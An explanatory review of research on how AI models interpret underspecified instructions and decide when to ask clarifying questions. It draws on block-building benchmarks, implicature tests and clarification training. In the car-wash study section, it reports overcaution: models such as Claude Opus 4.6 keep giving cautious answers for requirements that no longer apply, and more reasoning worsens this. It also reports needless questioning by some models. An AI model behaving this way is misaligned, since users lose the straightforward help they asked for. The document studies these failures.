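Inverse reward design can also make a robot overconfident if the robot is wrong about where its designer tested it. Hadfield-Menell imagines a company that tests its household robots in a warehouse full of mock homes. Once a robot leaves the warehouse, it can't tell which omissions were deliberate unless it knows what the warehouse contained.

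Suppose Alice's robot wrongly believes that she tested it on the map with the four-step route through lava. It reasons that if lava were worth −10, she would have seen it drive into the lava and almost certainly added a penalty. The robot therefore takes the missing penalty as strong evidence that lava is harmless. With α = 1, its probability that lava is worth −10 falls from 1/3 to about 0.1%, and even a robot that takes precautions against every risk above 1% will drive in. To avoid this, Alice has to give the robot a record of the test world along with her reward function.

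## “Stack three blocks”: when a language model should guess and when it should ask

Alice's robot had to decide by itself what her missing lava penalty meant, but a language model can usually ask. Suppose someone tells it to build a tower of blue blocks and then says, "Stack three blocks to the left of it." She hasn't named a colour, so blocks of any colour would satisfy the literal instruction. But a cooperative speaker would have mentioned a change of colour, so she probably means blue. The model can use blue blocks and risk being wrong, or ask her and take up her time.

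*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) turns this choice into a test called Build What I Mean, in which a builder takes instructions from two speakers. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a colour or a number only when it matches the structure she has just described. What Literal Lisa says is reliable, but her omissions often mislead. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which eight are complete, six lack a colour and six lack a number. Filling the gap from context gives the right answer for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but only four of Lisa's. After each attempt, the builder sees the structure the speaker had in mind.

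Lisa never explicitly cancels an implicature, but the builder can learn from experience to stop drawing inferences from what she leaves out. A builder who keeps drawing them makes the same mistake as Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot when it assumes that someone is teaching it and they aren't.

### The price of a question

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The builder can ask one question per instruction for 5 points, and the answer is always right. If $p$ is the probability that the builder's guess is correct, its average scores are

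$$\text{guess: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 10 - 5 = 5$$

These are equal when $p$ is 0.75, so the builder should ask whenever its guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. With Pia the guess is always right, so asking lowers the score by 5 points. With Lisa the guess is right a third of the time and loses 3.3 points on average, so asking raises the average score by 8.3 points.

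A builder who never makes a construction mistake would earn these totals:

| Policy | From Pia | From Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, always follow the context | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Ask about every omission | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask Lisa about every omission, never ask Pia | 200 | 140 | 340 |

The builder isn't told which kind of speaker it is facing, but it can find out quickly. Suppose it starts by considering the two kinds equally likely. Its first guess has a two-thirds chance of being right, so it should ask. If the answer contradicts the context, the speaker must be Lisa, and the builder should keep asking. If the answer agrees with the context, the probability that the speaker is Pia rises to 75%, and the next guess has an 83% chance of being right. The builder should then guess until a guess fails.

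### What three models did

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. In the first experiment, the models couldn't ask questions. They built each structure and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 4.

| Model | Followed the context with Pia | Followed the context with Lisa | Fall in confidence with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
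| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 92% | 0.1 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini were less confident with Lisa only when her instructions were incomplete. When instructions were complete, all three models built more than 95% of the structures correctly and were almost fully confident, whoever was speaking. So the drop in confidence did not simply reflect a general judgment that Lisa was a bad instructor.

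They also began to guess other colours and heights, which is rarely a good idea. A builder who knows that "blue" is probably wrong still doesn't know which colour is right. With Lisa, blue has a one-third chance of being right, and if the remaining chance is split equally among more than two other colours, each of them is less likely than blue.

In the second experiment, the models could ask questions at the prices above. The points in the last column follow from the accuracy and the number of questions:

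| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures right | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and Gemini asked about nearly every omission from either speaker. Gemini built more of the structures correctly but earned fewer points, because it lost so many points by asking questions. All three earned less than the 240 points that a flawless builder would get by never asking.

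Part of that shortfall must come from mistakes in building rather than interpretation, because Gemini had the missing detail for almost every instruction and still got one structure in seven wrong. Such mistakes have little effect on when a builder should ask. If it builds correctly 86% of the time when it knows everything, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.71.

### Noticing without asking

Bila and colleagues conclude that the models detected Lisa's unreliability but did not use it when deciding whether to ask. This fits GPT-5.1 best, because its confidence dropped clearly with Lisa but it asked her no questions. It fits Claude less well, because Claude's confidence barely changed.

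The two experiments were separate, so the evidence for a gap is indirect. Asking a model to rate its confidence after every structure may make it respond to something it would otherwise have ignored. The researchers also chose models that had rated incomplete instructions lower in a pilot test, and left out Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1, whose ratings were always close to the maximum. Models in general may therefore be less sensitive to incomplete instructions than these three.

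What the models wrote afterwards suggests another explanation. They all considered Pia's instructions easier to follow but thought Lisa left out more information, although both speakers left out the same amount. A builder who sees omissions in general as the problem, rather than Lisa's in particular, might well ask about all of them, which would fit what Gemini and Claude did. GPT-5.1 may have been deterred by the penalty for asking, because in a pilot without one, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

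People were better than the models at telling the speakers apart, and their confidence fell more with Lisa than any model's did. In a version where people could type questions, the 40 who asked at least one did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They asked Lisa 35% more questions than Pia, while Claude asked her 12% more. The comparison is loose because the people got no replies and lost no points for asking, and another 40 asked nothing. Those who did ask also asked Pia plenty of questions that she had given them no reason to ask. The results show that people's questions depended on the speaker, but not that people would have scored well on the models' version of the game.

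### Understanding what someone implies

A builder has to recognise what a speaker implies before it can decide whether to trust the implication. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested language models on exchanges where an indirect reply means yes or no, such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves." Many models did little better than chance, and results depended heavily on how developers had fine-tuned them. The same year, Jennifer Hu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to compare models with people on several kinds of implied meaning. According to the summary of that work by Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) in *CEI*, models matched people on conventional implicatures but did worse when the meaning depended on the particular context.

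Small open models now come close to people on both tests. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reason as an RSA listener does, by comparing what the speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else. A model wrote its own practice questions, discarded the worse half, and learned from answers that made this comparison. The training used no human labels and no stronger model.

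| Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Hu's test | Ruis's test | Working out what a name stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| After general practice in pragmatics | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| After practice with alternatives | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

The middle row is the most useful comparison, because that model had the same kind of training but no instructions to consider what else the speaker could have said. It gained about three of the 5.5 points of average improvement, so considering alternatives accounts for a little under half. The advantage on Hu's test is small enough to be chance. After the full training, the model made about half as many errors from reading too literally or missing the speaker's intention, but it was no less likely to draw conclusions that the text didn't support, which is the problem a builder has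 with Lisa.

### One "if" for every occasion

Models do less well when the same word, such as "if," calls for different inferences in different sentences. If Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50," and he doesn't mow it, most people conclude that he won't be paid. If she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," the pizza is presumably there whether he is hungry or not.

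For *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues gave such sentences to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People drew the expected inference more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, and 57% of the time for those like the pizza one. Most models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the strict logic of "if", under which Mary's sentence settles neither question. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 therefore got 97% of the lawn sentences right and 17% of the pizza ones.

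Llama had the best average of any model, so a high score here is poor evidence of flexible reasoning, as it was for the people Mayn and Demberg studied. The low scores are also weaker evidence against the models than they appear. The questions asked what was true "based on what Mary says", and the scoring counts "her words don't settle it" as an error, although that answer is defensible.

Chun and colleagues tested models on something closer to everyday indirectness, using 300 short scenes they wrote in which a speaker is, for example, sarcastic, evasive or passive-aggressive. Models had to name the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight, so random guessing would get 12.5%. The best of seven models, Llama 3.1 70B, matched the annotators' label 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini each got 19%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 13%. Asking the models to reason step by step made little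 difference.

It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a weakness in the models. All three annotators agreed on only 14% of the scenes. In one scene, someone tells a sibling who is skipping dinner duty again, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead." One annotator chose sadness, one surprise and one joy. Also, over a third of Gemini's replies were counted as wrong because their format was unreadable. The sarcasm results are better evidence of a real weakness, because the annotators agreed most on sarcasm and the models did worst on it, averaging 15%.

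### Judging and producing

Someone who can recognize an appropriate reply may still fail to produce one. If you ask how old the current king of France is, a good reply points out that there isn't one. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared how well 14 models judged and produced language in tasks like this. On one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral 7B challenged the assumption only 2% of the time, but more than 30% of the time it correctly judged whether other replies had done so.

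Many small models judged language better than they produced it, but newer ones sometimes did the reverse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose correctly between pairs such as "the" and "a" when completing a sentence, but were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate when judging completed sentences. When GPT-4o correctly judged a reply to a false assumption, it was more likely to handle the question well itself, while Llama 8B was slightly less likely to. A model's judgments therefore don't reliably predict what it will do. This makes GPT-5.1's confidence ratings and its failure to ask Lisa a question less surprising, although rating confidence and asking a question aren't quite the same as these tasks.

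### A birdhouse and a car wash

Someone who shows a model a finished birdhouse may want congratulations or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this difference inside six small open models. The messages all ended the same way ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."), and only an earlier clause showed whether the sender was proud or wanted blunt comments.

Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to use a model's internal activity just before it replied to tell the two apart. Tested on wordings it had never seen, the probe was right every time for all six models, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. When the sender only hinted at what she wanted, such as by calling it a birthday present or saying it was for her portfolio, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-only classifier.

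The replies were less reliable. Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B respected a wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, respected it 82% to 93% of the time.

A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so Kwon also altered the models' internal activity directly, pushing it towards "wants recognition". The three weaker models then respected the wish 85% to 98% of the time, which is good evidence that the information can affect the reply. But the push would be a crude fix, because it also made the two Qwen models almost stop criticising work even when people had asked for criticism. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked about as well as the push, but telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered its rate from 65% to 45%.

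Those models apparently detected a wish but didn't act on it. A model can also act on a requirement that isn't there. If you ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. But if you only want to collect a receipt you left there, you can walk. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 situations with an unstated requirement, and on altered versions where the requirement no longer applied.

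Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did 13 to 29 percentage points worse when the requirement was gone, because they kept giving the cautious answer. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and three others did about equally well with and without the requirement. Two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, tended to make the opposite mistake and overlook requirements that did apply. A test with only the original car-wash question would have given the first seven models credit for a cautious answer they tended to give whether or not the requirement applied.

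More deliberation strengthened the habit. When Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned before answering, the gap between its two scores grew from 28 points to 85, and GPT-5.4's grew from 3 to 57. Prompts that told models to list preconditions or think step by step had a similar effect. They barely improved the answers when a requirement applied and led models to find requirements where there were none.

Li and colleagues say the problem is that models fail to use knowledge they already have. Their evidence comes from two open models and fits this account well in only one. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe could detect with 88% accuracy whether the requirement applied, but copying in the internal activity from a prompt that stated the requirement openly had almost no effect on the answer. In Qwen3-14B, the same operation had a large effect, so the information could influence that model's decision.

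### Clearer speakers

Sometimes the problem lies with the speakers rather than the listener. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had language models build block structures in teams of four. Three directors each saw one side of the target and gave instructions, and a builder chose which to follow. A single model that could see everything completed more than 90% of the structure. When the directors had to share what they knew through instructions, teams typically advanced by less than 10 percentage points in 20 turns.

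The researchers told some builders to take instructions at face value and others to check them against questions based on Grice's maxims. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the Gricean prompt raised average progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points, a difference on the border of statistical significance. When the newer GPT-5.4-mini played the directors, average progress was 7.9 points without the prompt and 8.4 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer directors already spoke clearly enough for a literal builder. This matches the simulations by Naszádi and colleagues, in which clearer descriptions helped more than a cleverer listener.

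The harm depended on which maxim the director broke. False descriptions and irrelevant instructions made moves fail because they left the builder with nothing correct to do. Long-winded instructions from one weaker director made the older builder's moves fail more often, but the newer builder could compensate for them. Giving two instructions at once, which the researchers counted as a breach of Manner, had almost no effect.

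### Learning what to ask

Build What I Mean makes the choice of question easy, since only one detail is missing. With an open-ended request, the assistant also has to work out which question is worth asking. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what they are eating or what wood the table is made of, and the second matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. They define the value of a question $a$, after a conversation $h$, as

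$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $o$ is the answer, $y$ is what the assistant produces and $U(y)$ is how good that is for the user. The first term is how well the assistant can expect to do after hearing the answer, and the second is how well it can expect to do now. In the block game, these are 10 and $20p - 10$, so a question is worth $20(1-p)$ points. That is more than the 5 points lost by asking when $p$ is below 0.75, as before.

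To train an assistant, M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, removed some details and rewrote the rest as short requests. The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the assistant did better by asking the important questions early.

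The training carried over to real users. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped them match reference images significantly better, while asking significantly fewer questions and taking less of their time. But the researchers had given people their goals, as in the flight-booking game, so we can't tell from the study how well the assistant would help someone who is still deciding what she wants.

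The simulated users also differed from Gricean speakers like Pia, who leaves out only what her listener can work out. The procedure was more likely to remove a detail from their requests if it was important. An assistant trained on these requests has good reason to treat an omission as a gap to fill, and it gets no practice in recognising when it can infer the answer from the omission itself. A natural next step would be to add some users like Pia to the training.

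Robots also have to choose what to ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays attention to the laptop, but not to how close the mug comes to people. The robot works out from her demonstrations which features she taught poorly. It then shows her two routes that differ mainly in those features, tells her what it is unsure about and asks which route she prefers. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, it helped both to target the poorly taught features and to explain the robot's uncertainty. The method doesn't decide whether to ask a question at all.

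### What developers ask for

Anthropic's constitution, a 2026 document about how the company wants Claude to behave, tells it to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants her essay to flow better probably doesn't want the content rewritten. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation and ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec also tells models to consider both the wording of an instruction and the intention behind it. It advises them to ask when the harm from a wrong assumption would outweigh the trouble of a question.

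OpenAI's rule is close to the calculation in the block game, but GPT-5.1 didn't follow the rule there. The prompt stated the penalties, and Lisa's omissions were misleading two times out of three, so the model should have asked her about nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia about most of her omissions, even though they stop being genuinely ambiguous once a builder has seen a few. Anthropic published the constitution after releasing that model, so this doesn't test whether the constitution works. Claude Opus 4.6's answers about car washes and the like look more like the overly liberal reading that the constitution warns against, since the model acted on needs the person no longer had.

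The guidance is sensible, but a general instruction to think about what people want may not produce the right behaviour. In the experiments by Kwon and by Li and colleagues, such prompts made models perform worse. Training models to follow the guidance may work better than prompting them. Training with both Pias and Lisas would at least reward a model for telling them apart.

The right amount of asking also depends on the stakes. If a correct guess gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$ and a question costs $c$, a model should ask when

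$$(1-p)(G+L) > c$$

Under the block game's scoring, that means asking when $p$ is below 0.75. If a wrong guess deleted someone's files and lost 1,000 points instead of 10, the model should ask unless it was more than 99.5% sure. If a wrong guess was easy for the user to undo and lost only 1 point, the model should guess whenever it was more than about 55% sure. GPT-5.1's tendency not to ask Lisa would have been right if the penalty for each question had been more than 13.3 points. With any smaller penalty, a builder who knows both speakers should ask about Lisa's omissions and trust Pia's.
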